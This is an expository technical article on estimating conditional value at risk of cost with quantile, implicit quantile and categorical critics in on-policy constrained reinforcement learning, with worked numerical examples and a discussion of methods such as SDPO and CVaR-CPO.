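# Quantile and distributional cost critics as CVaR estimators in on-policy constrained reinforcement learning

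## What does a CVaR cost limit ask for, and why estimate it with a learned critic?

Reinforcement learning trains a program to act by trial and error. At each step the program observes a state (say, where a robot is and what lies around it), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and in current work it is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end of the task. Ordinary training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward per episode.

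In constrained reinforcement learning, each step has a cost as well as a reward. The cost is a non-negative number that measures something undesirable, such as one point for every step a robot spends inside a hazard zone. The policy must collect as much reward as it can while keeping cost within a budget d. Formally, the problem is a constrained Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states and actions, the probabilities of moving to each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, one or more cost functions, and a limit for each cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an early method for training neural network policies in this setting. CPO limits the expected total cost, and most later methods do the same.

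"Total cost" can mean either the episode cost or the cost return. The episode cost is the plain sum of costs over one complete episode. The cost return is the sum from a given point onward, usually discounted, so that a cost k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37. Discounting keeps long sums finite and makes learning more stable, but it can also make the two totals very different for the same episode.

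### What the average leaves out

A limit on expected cost allows episodes with very high cost if they are rare enough. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that incurs cost 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and cost 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, although one episode in ten incurs four times that budget.

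Trained policies behave this way too. Tetteh and Fleming ran CPO, an on-policy method with a mean-cost limit, on a simulated task in which a robot drives to goals among hazards. The mean episode cost was 19, under the budget of 25, but the worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. Across five mean-cost algorithms and three navigation tasks, the worst 10% averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Nearly all of those policies also exceeded the mean limit, so part of the problem was already visible in the mean.

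Two measures from finance describe the expensive end of a distribution. Write F⁻¹(u) for the u-quantile of episode cost, the smallest value that at least a share u of episodes do not exceed. Value at risk, VaR, is the threshold where the worst fraction α begins, so VaR_α = F⁻¹(1−α). Conditional value at risk, CVaR, is the average cost over that worst fraction:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du .$$

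Here α always means the tail fraction, so α = 0.1 refers to the worst 10% of episodes. Several papers instead use α for the confidence level, so their α = 0.95 is α = 0.05 here. Others study rewards rather than costs, where the bad outcomes are in the lower tail and the signs flip.

For the policy with 90 free episodes and 10 costly ones, every quantile above level 0.9 equals 100, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. The policy therefore violates a CVaR limit of 25, although it satisfies a mean limit of 25. It would also satisfy a VaR limit of 25, because 90% of episodes have zero cost, which makes VaR at α = 0.1 equal to 0. This example also shows why the integral is the safer definition of CVaR. Many texts describe CVaR as the mean of all outcomes at or above VaR, which is correct for continuous distributions. Here, every episode's cost is at or above the VaR of 0, so that definition gives 10, the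 ordinary mean.

The choice of α matters as much as that of d. The same policy has a CVaR of 50 at α = 0.2 and 25 at α = 0.4, where it would just meet the limit. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean. A CVaR limit requires the average cost of the worst episodes to stay within budget, so individual episodes can still exceed it. Meeting the CVaR limit also implies meeting the corresponding VaR limit, since the average of a tail cannot be lower than the point where the tail starts.

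An equivalent definition, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, turns the tail average into a minimisation over one extra number η:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

VaR is always a minimiser. In the example, any η between 0 and 100 gives 100. This form is useful because it contains only an ordinary expectation, which an algorithm can estimate by averaging over samples. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, used it to build an on-policy algorithm for CVaR-constrained problems. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts the VaR estimate η fastest, the policy more slowly, and slowest of all a multiplier that sets how heavily excess tail cost counts against the policy. Chow and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges to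 a locally optimal policy.

### Estimating the tail from one batch of episodes

Training has to estimate CVaR from experience because the cost distribution of a neural network policy isn't known in advance, and on-policy methods have little experience to use at any one time. They collect a batch of episodes with the current policy, use it to update the policy, and then collect a new batch, because the old episodes describe behaviour that the policy no longer has. Off-policy methods store and reuse past steps, which takes less new data but mixes the behaviour of many earlier policies.

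The main on-policy methods keep each update small so that the batch remains representative of the new policy. A trust-region method such as CPO maximises the estimated improvement subject to a cap on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, which measures how far the action probabilities have moved. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) achieves a similar effect with less computation. For each action in the batch, it computes the ratio of its new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a narrow band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. Both kinds of method weight actions by their advantage, which is how much more reward (or cost) an action brings than the policy's average behaviour from the same state.

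The direct way to estimate CVaR from a batch of N episodes is to average the αN most expensive. Tetteh and Fleming did this with 100 episodes after training, averaging the ten worst. Batches during training can be much smaller, which makes the estimate erratic. The policy above has a 10% chance of a cost of 100, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. With 20 episodes, the estimate is the average of the two worst. In about 12% of batches no costly episode occurs and the estimate is 0, which makes the policy look perfectly safe. In 27% exactly one occurs and the estimate is 50. In the remaining 61% the estimate is correct. The average estimate is therefore 74, well below the true value.

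At α = 0.05, the same 20 episodes leave only one in the tail, so the CVaR estimate is the largest cost observed. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) notes this about its own evaluation, which uses 20 test episodes per policy.

To reduce CVaR, an algorithm also needs its gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived one for rewards. For a continuous episode cost C it reads

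$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\Big[(C-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;\Big|\;C\ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\Big].$$

The sum over t, called the score, is the direction that makes that episode's actions more likely. Stepping against the gradient makes the actions of expensive episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each episode exceeds the threshold. The sampled version sorts the episodes by cost to find an empirical threshold, then averages over those beyond it. Any constant works as a baseline in the ordinary policy gradient, but here the baseline must be VaR, because changing the policy also moves the boundary of the tail and the VaR term accounts for that movement. Tamar and colleagues showed that without this term the estimator does not converge to the correct gradient, and that the error can be arbitrarily large.

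Even the correct version is biased, because the empirical threshold is a biased estimate of VaR, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. The estimate also breaks down in very small batches. Tamar and colleagues set the threshold at the αN-th worst episode. With 20 episodes and α = 0.05, that is the worst episode, so its excess over the threshold is zero and the whole gradient is zero. Moving the threshold to the next-worst episode would leave one episode to determine the direction of the update.

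How fast does the noise grow as the tail gets thinner? An appendix to BCPPO bounds it for an idealised estimator that knows the true VaR. Suppose costs never exceed C_max and the length of the score never exceeds W. Each episode contributes its score times its excess, divided by α. The square of that contribution is at most W²C²_max/α², but it is nonzero only with probability α, so its average is at most W²C²_max/α. Averaging over N independent episodes gives

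$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - g\rVert^2 \le \frac{W^2 C_{\max}^2}{\alpha N}.$$

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives a rate that matches the upper bound, which alone does not prove that the noise is this large. Under regularity assumptions, for unbiased estimates from N complete episodes, the variance of both the CVaR constraint value and its gradient, relative to their squared size, scales as 1/(αN). Intuitively, only the worst αN episodes contribute to the estimate. Going from the worst 10% to the worst 1% therefore takes ten times as many episodes for the same relative precision. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) notes that users often want α between 0.01 and 0.05, which means discarding 95% to 99% of each batch.

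Greenberg and colleagues also identified a failure that more data would not fix. If the worst outcomes are all equal and make up more than a fraction α of episodes, small changes in how often they occur do not change CVaR, so its gradient is zero. At α = 0.1, for example, a policy that incurs a cost of 100 in 40% of episodes has a CVaR of 100, and so does a safer policy that incurs it in 20%. In their maze experiment, which maximised the CVaR of reward and had no cost limit, 90% of one policy's episodes ended with the same low return.

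Poor sample efficiency is still a problem for CVaR policy gradients, and it motivates both *Return Capping* (2025) and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026). Some remedies don't require a learned cost distribution. Tamar and colleagues sampled bad outcomes more often and reweighted them, which more than doubled the speed of convergence in a Tetris experiment at α = 0.01. Greenberg and colleagues steered the simulator towards dangerous conditions, which is possible only where the trainer controls those conditions. *Return Capping* limits how much a good episode can count, so that every episode stays in the update. All three methods optimise the CVaR of reward. Tangri and Calliess do work with cost limits on-policy, but they replace CVaR with a more conservative bound computed from the mean and variance of cost.

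### What a critic offers, and what it costs

One remedy is to learn the tail of the cost return with a critic, a network trained to predict the return that follows a given state or state-action pair. An ordinary cost critic predicts the expected cost return, whereas a quantile cost critic predicts several quantiles of it. Averaging the quantiles above level 1−α gives a CVaR estimate for that state or state-action pair.

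Training a critic requires a target for each prediction. A Monte Carlo target is the cost accumulated from that step to the end of the episode. Bootstrapping instead adds the cost of the step just observed to the critic's own discounted prediction at the next state, which gives the target c_t + γV(s_{t+1}) for an expected-cost critic V. Each transition from one state to the next can then be used for training before the episode ends.

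Chow and colleagues turned to critics because their episode-based algorithm treats a whole trajectory as one observation, which they said may give gradient estimates high variance when trajectories are long. The versions they added update after every step. Their critic is related to today's quantile critics, but it was linear and predicted an expectation, on a state extended with the cost accumulated so far. Episodes in the tasks that Tetteh and Fleming used last up to 1,000 steps, so 20 full-length episodes contain 20,000 transitions, which the sorting estimator at α = 0.05 reduces to one number from one episode.

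Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so those 20,000 transitions carry far less information than 20,000 independent samples would, but they still carry information that the episode totals lose. A near-collision in one layout of obstacles changes the network's predictions for similar layouts, including those in episodes with a low total cost. The critic's parameters also retain information from earlier batches after the algorithm discards the episodes.

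A critic can also distinguish between the actions within an episode. The sampled gradient weights every action in a costly episode by the same excess, so if a robot drives well for 900 steps and then turns into a hazard, it penalizes the 900 good steps as well as the turn. These errors cancel over many episodes, but they are unlikely to cancel when each batch has only one or two tail episodes. A critic that takes the action as an input can assign a high tail cost to the turn and a low one to the steps before it.

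How much of the sampling problem a learned critic removes depends on where the algorithm uses it. Tangri and Calliess tested CVaR-CPO, an on-policy trust-region method that constrains CVaR with a distributional cost critic, on a small grid world over 30 training seeds. The relative variance of its constraint value and gradient still rose as α shrank. They say that methods of this type use learned quantiles to locate the edge of the tail but still compute the constraint gradient from the worst fraction of trajectories. If that is right, the gradient still depends on only a few of the sampled trajectories when α is small. A critic can also learn about a type of accident that never occurs in its data only by extrapolating from something similar. Greenberg and colleagues argue that the limitations they found in sampled gradients also apply to distributional methods.

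A learned critic introduces bias. A bootstrapped target contains the critic's own errors, so a mistake about one state spreads to the states that lead to it. The critic can also estimate slightly the wrong quantity. Tetteh and Fleming observe that a distributional critic estimates discounted cost from a state and action onward, which is not interchangeable with the undiscounted cost of complete episodes that they use to judge safety.

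Errors in a learned critic are harder to detect than sampling noise. If a sample estimate of CVaR jumps from 100 to 0 when we collect another batch, it is clearly unreliable, and collecting ten times as many episodes brings it close to the right value. A critic gives the same answer each time we query it at the same state, even if that answer is wrong. The obvious test is to compare the critic's CVaR with the costs of complete episodes, but this test also suffers from the shortage of tail data, since at α = 0.05 a batch of 20 episodes provides only one tail episode.

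## How does a quantile critic produce a CVaR estimate?

Each sample gives a quantile cost critic one value of the cost return, without indicating which quantile that value is. The critic can still learn a quantile by minimising the pinball loss over many samples, just as a network that minimises squared error learns their mean.

### The pinball loss

Let y be a sampled cost return, q the predicted τ-quantile, and u = y − q the error. The pinball loss is

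$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,\big(\tau - \mathbf{1}\{u<0\}\big) = \begin{cases}\tau\,u & \text{if } u\ge 0\\ (1-\tau)\,|u| & \text{if } u<0,\end{cases}$$

where the indicator 1{u<0} equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.95, a prediction that is 10 too low has a loss of 9.5, while one that is 10 too high has a loss of 0.5. Low predictions are so expensive that the best prediction is one that few outcomes exceed.

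The derivative shows exactly how few. For a continuous cost return with density f and cumulative distribution F, the expected loss is

$$L(q)=\tau\int_q^\infty (y-q)f(y)\,dy+(1-\tau)\int_{-\infty}^q (q-y)f(y)\,dy ,$$

and differentiating with respect to q gives

$$L'(q) = -\tau\,(1-F(q)) + (1-\tau)\,F(q) = F(q)-\tau .$$

The slope is negative when F(q) < τ and positive when F(q) > τ, so the minimum is at the q where F(q) = τ, the τ-quantile.

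The argument also works for distributions with jumps. For the earlier policy, which incurs cost 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest, F is 0.9 between 0 and 100. At τ = 0.95, the slope of the loss is therefore −0.05 between 0 and 100 and +0.05 above 100, so the minimum is at 100. At τ = 0.9, the slope is zero between 0 and 100, so any value from 0 to 100 minimises the loss.

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula had the same range of minimisers for this policy at α = 0.1, because the two expressions are nearly the same. Setting τ = 1−α and rearranging gives

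$$\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_{1-\alpha}(C-\eta)\big]=\eta+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,0)\big]-\mathbb{E}[C].$$

A single output trained at level 1−α therefore estimates VaR. Estimating CVaR requires either this formula or more outputs at higher levels.

With one sample at a time, gradient descent on the pinball loss changes the prediction q by β(τ − 1{y<q}), where β is the step size and y is the sampled outcome. The update depends on whether the outcome is above or below the prediction, but not on how far away it is. At τ = 0.95, an outcome above the prediction raises it by 0.95β and an outcome below lowers it by 0.05β, so nineteen outcomes below offset one above.

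Economists had long used this loss when Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, applied it to a neural network critic. (Their prose attaches the two weights the wrong way round, but their formula matches the one above.) They suspected that the abrupt change of slope at zero would hamper a neural network, so they also tried a smoothed version, the quantile Huber loss:

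$$\rho^\kappa_\tau(u)=\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}\{u<0\}\big|\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_\kappa(u)}{\kappa},\qquad \mathcal{L}_\kappa(u)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12u^2 & \text{if } |u|\le\kappa\\ \kappa\,(|u|-\tfrac12\kappa) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Their version omits the division by κ, which makes no difference because they used κ = 1. On 57 Atari games, the smoothed loss gave a median score of 211% of the human baseline, against 199% for the plain pinball loss. Those agents were trained off-policy on reward alone, and game scores don't measure how accurately a critic estimates the upper tail. With smoothing, the loss is also no longer minimized exactly at the quantile.

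### Fixed and sampled levels

The critic that Dabney, Rowland and colleagues built has N outputs, each tied to one quantile level for good. Together the outputs describe the cost return as N equally likely values. Output i stands for the slice of the distribution between levels (i−1)/N and i/N, and the best single value for a slice, measured by absolute distance, is its median. Each output therefore aims at the midpoint level

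$$\hat\tau_i=\frac{i-0.5}{N}.$$

With N = 4, the quantile levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. With N = 32, the highest level is 0.984, so no output targets the 0.99-quantile.

An implicit quantile network (IQN) takes the quantile level τ as an input instead of using a fixed grid of levels, so the same network can return a value for 0.95, 0.99 or anything between (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018, *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*). The network expands τ into 64 cosine terms, cos(πiτ) for i from 0 to 63, and a small trainable layer turns these into a vector the same length as the network's internal representation of the state. The network multiplies the two vectors element by element, and its remaining layers convert the product into a quantile value. The number of outputs no longer limits the detail of the distribution, though network size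 and amount of training still do.

During training, an IQN draws fresh quantile levels uniformly between 0 and 1 for each transition. In off-policy Atari experiments without a cost limit, eight levels were enough for most of the long-run improvement in score. Those agents chose actions by mean return, which weights all quantile levels equally. A CVaR estimate over the top 5% of levels needs more draws, because eight uniform draws all miss that range about 66% of the time, and 32 draws still miss it 19% of the time.

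### Where the training targets come from

The loss needs samples of the cost return. A Monte Carlo target supplies one directly, but most quantile critics bootstrap instead. The distributional Bellman equation justifies this:

$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=}c(s,a)+\gamma\,Z(S',A').$$

Here Z(s,a) is the random cost return after action a in state s, S′ is the random next state, and A′ is the action the policy picks there. The D above the equals sign means the two sides have the same distribution. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) names three sources of randomness on the right-hand side: the immediate reward (here the cost), the transition to the next state and action, and the return from there onward.

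The equation holds for whole distributions but not for individual quantile levels. Suppose that, without discounting, state s leads with equal probability to state A, where 6% of outcomes cost 100 and the rest cost 0, or to state B, where every outcome costs 0. The 0.95-quantile is 100 at A and 0 at B. From s, only 3% of outcomes cost 100, so the 0.95-quantile is 0. If the critic trained its 0.95 output at s only on the 0.95 output at the next state, the target would be 100 half the time and the prediction would settle at 100. Each output at s therefore has to train on every output at the next state.

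Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, repeated bootstrapping converges to the correct distribution when the critic can represent any distribution. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the area between two cumulative distribution curves. Each application of the equation to every state and action multiplies the largest such error by at most γ. Dabney and colleagues extended the result to critics that keep only N quantiles, using the largest gap between two quantile functions as the distance. Repeated updates then converge to a unique set of values, but these can differ from the true quantiles because each update discards detail between the levels.

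Both proofs assume exact updates at every state and do not cover neural networks. They do match on-policy training in that the critic evaluates the current policy. Bellemare and colleagues showed that the update may fail to shrink the error when the policy instead always switches to the action with the best predicted mean, as in the Atari agents.

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues also tested the N-quantile update on a small grid world with random wind. They measured the true return distribution from the start state by running a fixed policy 1,000 times. With 32 quantiles, the Wasserstein distance between the learned and measured distributions fell towards its minimum over 10,000 episodes. This is only indirect evidence about how well a neural network estimates the upper tail of cost, because the experiment used a tabular critic, rewards instead of costs, and a distance over the whole distribution.

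### State critics and state-action critics

The cost return from a state, Z(s), includes the randomness of the policy's first action, whereas Z(s,a) fixes that action and leaves later ones to the policy. The CVaR of Z(s) can therefore differ from the average CVaR of Z(s,a) over the policy's actions. If a policy chooses equally often between an action that always costs 0 and one that always costs 10, the state's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10, while the CVaRs of the two actions average 5.

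The state critic has the simpler target, c + γZ(s′), which does not require a next action. This target is valid only if the action in the data came from the policy being evaluated, as it does with on-policy data. Off-policy methods reuse actions from older policies, so they usually learn Z(s,a) and sample the next action from the current policy.

Zhang and Weng (2021), in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, used a state critic in SDPO, an on-policy method that combines PPO with an IQN. They argue that a distribution that depends only on the state is easier to learn and is enough to estimate the advantage. SDPO can handle CVaR constraints, but their experiments constrained the CVaR of rewards and the expectation of costs. Hou and colleagues used a state-action critic in QR PPO, an on-policy method they built to compare with BCPPO.

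### One update, step by step

Take a critic with N outputs, θ₁(s) to θ_N(s), and one transition from s to s′ with cost c. The critic first predicts the N quantiles at s′. Multiplying each by γ and adding c gives N targets, or simply c if the episode ended. The algorithm treats these targets as constants and changes only the predictions at s. It subtracts each prediction from each target, which gives N² errors, and weights every error by the level of the prediction:

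$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\rho_{\hat\tau_i}\big(c+\gamma\,\theta_j(s')-\theta_i(s)\big).$$

An IQN uses the same loss with two independent sets of sampled quantile levels, one for the predictions and one for the targets. Targets can also span several steps before using the critic's prediction, as in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*.

For example, let N = 4, c = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the critic predicts quantiles of 0, 10, 20 and 40 at s′, the targets are 1, 10, 19 and 37. At s, it currently predicts 2, 6, 12 and 16. Under the pinball loss, each prediction moves in proportion to its quantile level minus the share of targets below it. We use a step size of 4 to make the movement easy to see.

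| Level | Prediction at s | Errors against the four targets | Share of targets below | Level minus share | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 2 | −1, 8, 17, 35 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 1.5 |
| 0.375 | 6 | −5, 4, 13, 31 | 0.25 | +0.125 | 6.5 |
| 0.625 | 12 | −11, −2, 7, 25 | 0.50 | +0.125 | 12.5 |
| 0.875 | 16 | −15, −6, 3, 21 | 0.50 | +0.375 | 17.5 |

The loss falls from 19.5 to 18.75. The quantile Huber loss with κ = 1 would produce the same moves, because every error here is at least 1 in size.

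The top output moves furthest because half of the targets lie above it when only an eighth should. For α = 0.25, the top output alone represents the worst quarter of outcomes, so the CVaR estimate at s rises from 16 to 17.5. For α = 0.5, the estimate is the average of the top two outputs, which rises from 14 to 15.

If the critic were trained on this transition repeatedly with the same targets, its top output would take 36 updates to climb from 16 to 37. The climb is slow because once the output passes 19, three quarters of the targets lie below it and each step shrinks to 0.5. In a real network the outputs share parameters, so an update at one state also changes the other outputs and the predictions at similar states.

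### Reading CVaR from the outputs

CVaR is the average of the quantile function between levels 1−α and 1. With a fixed grid, the simplest estimate is the mean of all outputs whose level is at least 1−α. Hou and colleagues do this in QR PPO, with 32 outputs and a tail fraction α of 0.05. On the midpoint grid, only two outputs have a level of at least 0.95 (0.953 and 0.984), so the estimate is their mean.

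Another option is to average the top αN outputs, with αN rounded up to a whole number. For 32 outputs and α = 0.05, this rounding rule also takes two outputs. At α = 0.1, the level rule takes three outputs (9.4% of outcomes) and the rounding rule takes four (12.5%). At α = 0.01, no output has a level of 0.99 or more, so the level rule has nothing to average, while the rounding rule returns the top output, which represents the worst 3.1% of outcomes. The level rule has this problem whenever α is below 1/(2N).

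The small example shows how much the choice can matter. With the updated outputs 1.5, 6.5, 12.5 and 17.5 and α = 0.3, the level rule takes only the top output and gives 17.5. The rounding rule takes two and gives 15. Each output represents a quarter of the probability, so the exact CVaR of these four equally likely values includes all of the top output and one fifth of the next:

$$\frac{0.25\times17.5+0.05\times12.5}{0.3}\approx16.7 .$$

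These fractional weights remove the rounding problem, but the estimate still uses each output as the average of its slice, and a midpoint quantile generally differs from that average.

An IQN can estimate the CVaR integral directly, without a grid, by averaging its outputs at levels drawn uniformly between 1−α and 1. Dabney and colleagues introduced this rule for rewards, where the bad outcomes are in the lower tail, so the levels are drawn between 0 and α. Their agents used 32 sampled levels to choose an action. Zhang and Weng, also working with the lower tail of rewards, sort the sampled levels and weight each output by the gap between its level and the previous one, which corrects for levels that happen to fall close together.

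*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu et al., 2025) describes the version for costs used in ORAC, an off-policy method with a CVaR constraint. It draws quantile levels from the upper tail and queries the network at the midpoint between each pair of adjacent levels. The paper uses α for the tail fraction in its definition of CVaR, but for the confidence level in its sampling rule, which draws from the interval between α and 1. Using a tail fraction of 0.05 in that rule would average the top 95% of outcomes and give something close to the mean.

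McCarthy and colleagues also use the minimisation form of CVaR with a fixed-level critic. For a given threshold η, this form averages η + max(θ_i − η, 0)/α over all N outputs. In the four-output example with α = 0.25, setting η = 12.5 gives 17.5, the same as the top output, while setting η = 6.5 gives 23.5. CVaR is the minimum over η, so a poor threshold can only raise the estimate above the CVaR of the outputs. The algorithm therefore has to search for a good threshold as well as train the critic.

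All of these rules assume that outputs at higher quantile levels have higher values, but the pinball loss does not enforce this. Each rule gives the CVaR for a single state or state-action pair.

### Categorical critics

A categorical critic also predicts a distribution, but it fixes the possible values and learns their probabilities. The best-known example is C51, which Bellemare and colleagues introduced for rewards. Its network assigns a probability to each of 51 evenly spaced values between a chosen minimum and maximum. During training, the algorithm follows the Bellman equation by discounting the next state's values and adding the reward. It then clips any results that fall outside the range and divides each one's probability between the two nearest fixed values. The network learns to match the resulting probabilities as in a classification task.

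CVaR is easy to compute from a categorical critic by averaging the highest cost returns that make up a fraction α of the probability. But the critic clips returns to a fixed range, which is dangerous for a cost limit because it can hide violations. Suppose the range is 0 to 50 and the true cost return is 100 with probability 0.1. The critic puts that probability on 50, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 50 instead of 100. If the limit is 60, no policy can ever appear to violate it.

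A wider range avoids this, but it spaces the same number of values further apart. With a cost of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the cost return can't exceed 100, so a range from 0 to 100 is always wide enough, and 51 values would be 2 apart. Without discounting, an episode of 1,000 steps needs a range up to 1,000, and the 51 values would be 20 apart.

Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no single range suits a whole training run, because early exploratory policies and the final policy produce returns of very different sizes. Their method learns the range's two endpoints during training, and it matched a fixed range on most control tasks and beat it on several. Their critic uses the categories only to predict an expected return, so whether learned endpoints would extend far enough to cover a rare, high-cost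 tail remains untested. A quantile critic's outputs have no preset upper limit, so they can follow the targets to any cost.

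## How do on-policy algorithms use the estimate to update the policy?

A quantile critic can estimate the CVaR of the cost return from any state and action, but the policy update needs a gradient as well. For expected cost C, the policy gradient theorem supplies one from the critic's ordinary output:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[C]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t A_c(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

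where A_c is the cost advantage. PPO and CPO both rely on this result. It works because the expected cost from a state is the average of the expected costs of its actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them. CVaR doesn't average in this way.

### Why the critic's CVaR is not enough

Suppose each episode has one decision and α = 0.1. Action A always costs 50. Action B costs 100 in 4% of cases and nothing otherwise. A perfect critic would give a CVaR of 50 for A and 40 for B. An algorithm that used these values in place of expected costs in the formula above would make the policy choose B more often.

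That can be the wrong direction. A policy that picks each action half the time incurs a cost of 100 in 2% of episodes and 50 in another 50%. The worst 10% of episodes are the 2% that cost 100 and another 8% that cost 50, so the policy's CVaR is 60, higher than that of either action alone. If p is the probability of choosing B, the policy's CVaR is 50 + 20p for p up to about 0.94, so choosing B more often raises the CVaR throughout that range.

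The error comes from comparing the worst 10% of each action's costs separately, when the policy has only one tail and one threshold. In this range the policy's VaR is 50. A's cost never exceeds it, while B's exceeds it by 50 in 4% of cases, which contributes 0.04 × 50 / 0.1 = 20, the slope of 50 + 20p. Once the threshold η is fixed, the expected excess over it is an ordinary expectation, so the policy gradient theorem applies again. The gradient that Tamar and colleagues derived from whole episodes relies on the same fact.

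In a longer episode, the threshold for the remaining cost depends on what the episode has already cost. If the discounted cost before step t is G_t, the total exceeds η only when the cost return from step t exceeds (η − G_t)/γ^t. A quantile critic with N outputs θ_i could estimate the contribution of an action as

$$\frac{\gamma^t}{\alpha}\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\Big(\theta_i(s_t,a_t)-\frac{\eta-G_t}{\gamma^t},\;0\Big).$$

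This requires a good estimate of η and a record of past costs. It uses the entire part of the critic's distribution above a moving threshold instead of a fixed top 10%.

CVaR-CPO, the on-policy trust-region method that Tangri and Calliess tested, seems to come close to this. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) describes its critic as a quantile network whose quantiles cannot cross. If Tangri and Calliess describe such methods correctly, η comes from the critic and the excess comes from the sampled episodes, which is consistent with the CVaR gradient.

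### A barrier, and a gradient through the critic

SDPO, which Zhang and Weng proposed in 2021, uses the critic for the gradient as well. In each iteration it runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, updates an IQN on that batch, and then updates the policy on the same batch. It adds a logarithmic barrier to the PPO objective J_PPO:

$$\max_\theta\; J_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta)+\frac{\ln\big(d-\rho(\theta)\big)}{h}.$$

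Here ρ is the critic's estimate of the constrained quantity, such as CVaR, and d is its limit. The setting h, which Zhang and Weng call η, controls how close to the limit the barrier starts to matter. The policy moves along the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\mathrm{PPO}}-\frac{1}{h\,(d-\rho)}\,\nabla_\theta\rho .$$

The estimate therefore enters the update through both the direction ∇ρ and the weight that multiplies it. With d = 25 and h = 20, the weight is 0.005 when ρ is 15, 0.05 when ρ is 24 and 0.5 when ρ is 24.9. Small errors near the limit change the weight substantially. For example, if the correct value is 24 and the critic outputs 23, the weight on safety halves.

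The logarithm is undefined once ρ reaches d, so training has to start from a policy that already meets the constraint. Zhang and Weng argue that such a policy is often easy to find, since a robot can stand still and an investor can hold cash. Otherwise, an expert could provide a policy, or the algorithm could first train one in an imperfect simulator. All their experiments start from safe policies, and the published pseudocode has no recovery step if a later update raises ρ above d.

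They also prove that, under their conditions, the barrier solution's PPO objective is at most 1/h per constraint below that of the exact constrained solution. The proof treats the barrier weight as a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty per unit of constraint violation. It assumes that the barrier solution is the only stationary point of the resulting penalised objective. It also takes ρ as given, so the bound does not cover errors in the critic.

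That leaves ∇ρ. Zhang and Weng point out that it is the gradient of a critic with respect to the actor's parameters, and that the policy gradient theorem provides it only when ρ is linear, as an expectation is. Their solution for nonlinear measures is to connect the actor network to the critic network and let automatic differentiation do the rest. The natural reading is that the actor's output becomes the critic's action input. For a CVaR of cost, the calculation at one state would then be

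$$\nabla_\theta\rho=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial q_{\tau_k}(s,a)}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta},\qquad \tau_k\in[1-\alpha,\,1],$$

where q_τ is the critic's output at level τ. A change in θ changes the action, which changes the upper quantiles and hence their average.

This gradient, which Zhang and Weng call exact, is exact for the critic network but not necessarily for the policy's CVaR. Quantile regression fits the critic's values at the actions the policy took, but the loss doesn't constrain how those values change between actions. Automatic differentiation also treats the critic's weights as constants, although they encode how the policy behaves later in the episode. SDPO evaluates CVaR at the starting state, so a gradient through the action there would capture only the effect of changing the first action.

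The connection is also hard to reconcile with SDPO's state-only critic, which Zhang and Weng say is sufficient for the constraints. This critic has no action input through which θ could affect it. The main text does not explain how the two fit together, and the critic in the pseudocode still takes an action as input.

To relate the state critic to a state-action critic, they write

$$Z(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[Z(s')\big].$$

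Taken literally, this averages the random returns of all possible next states, whereas the distributional Bellman equation uses the return from one randomly drawn next state. Suppose an action has no immediate cost and leads with equal probability to a state where the remaining cost is certain to be 0 or a state where it is certain to be 100. Without discounting, averaging gives a certain cost of 50, so CVaR is 50 at every α. The actual cost is 0 or 100, and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. Averaging can never raise the CVaR of cost, because it removes the randomness in where the action leads.

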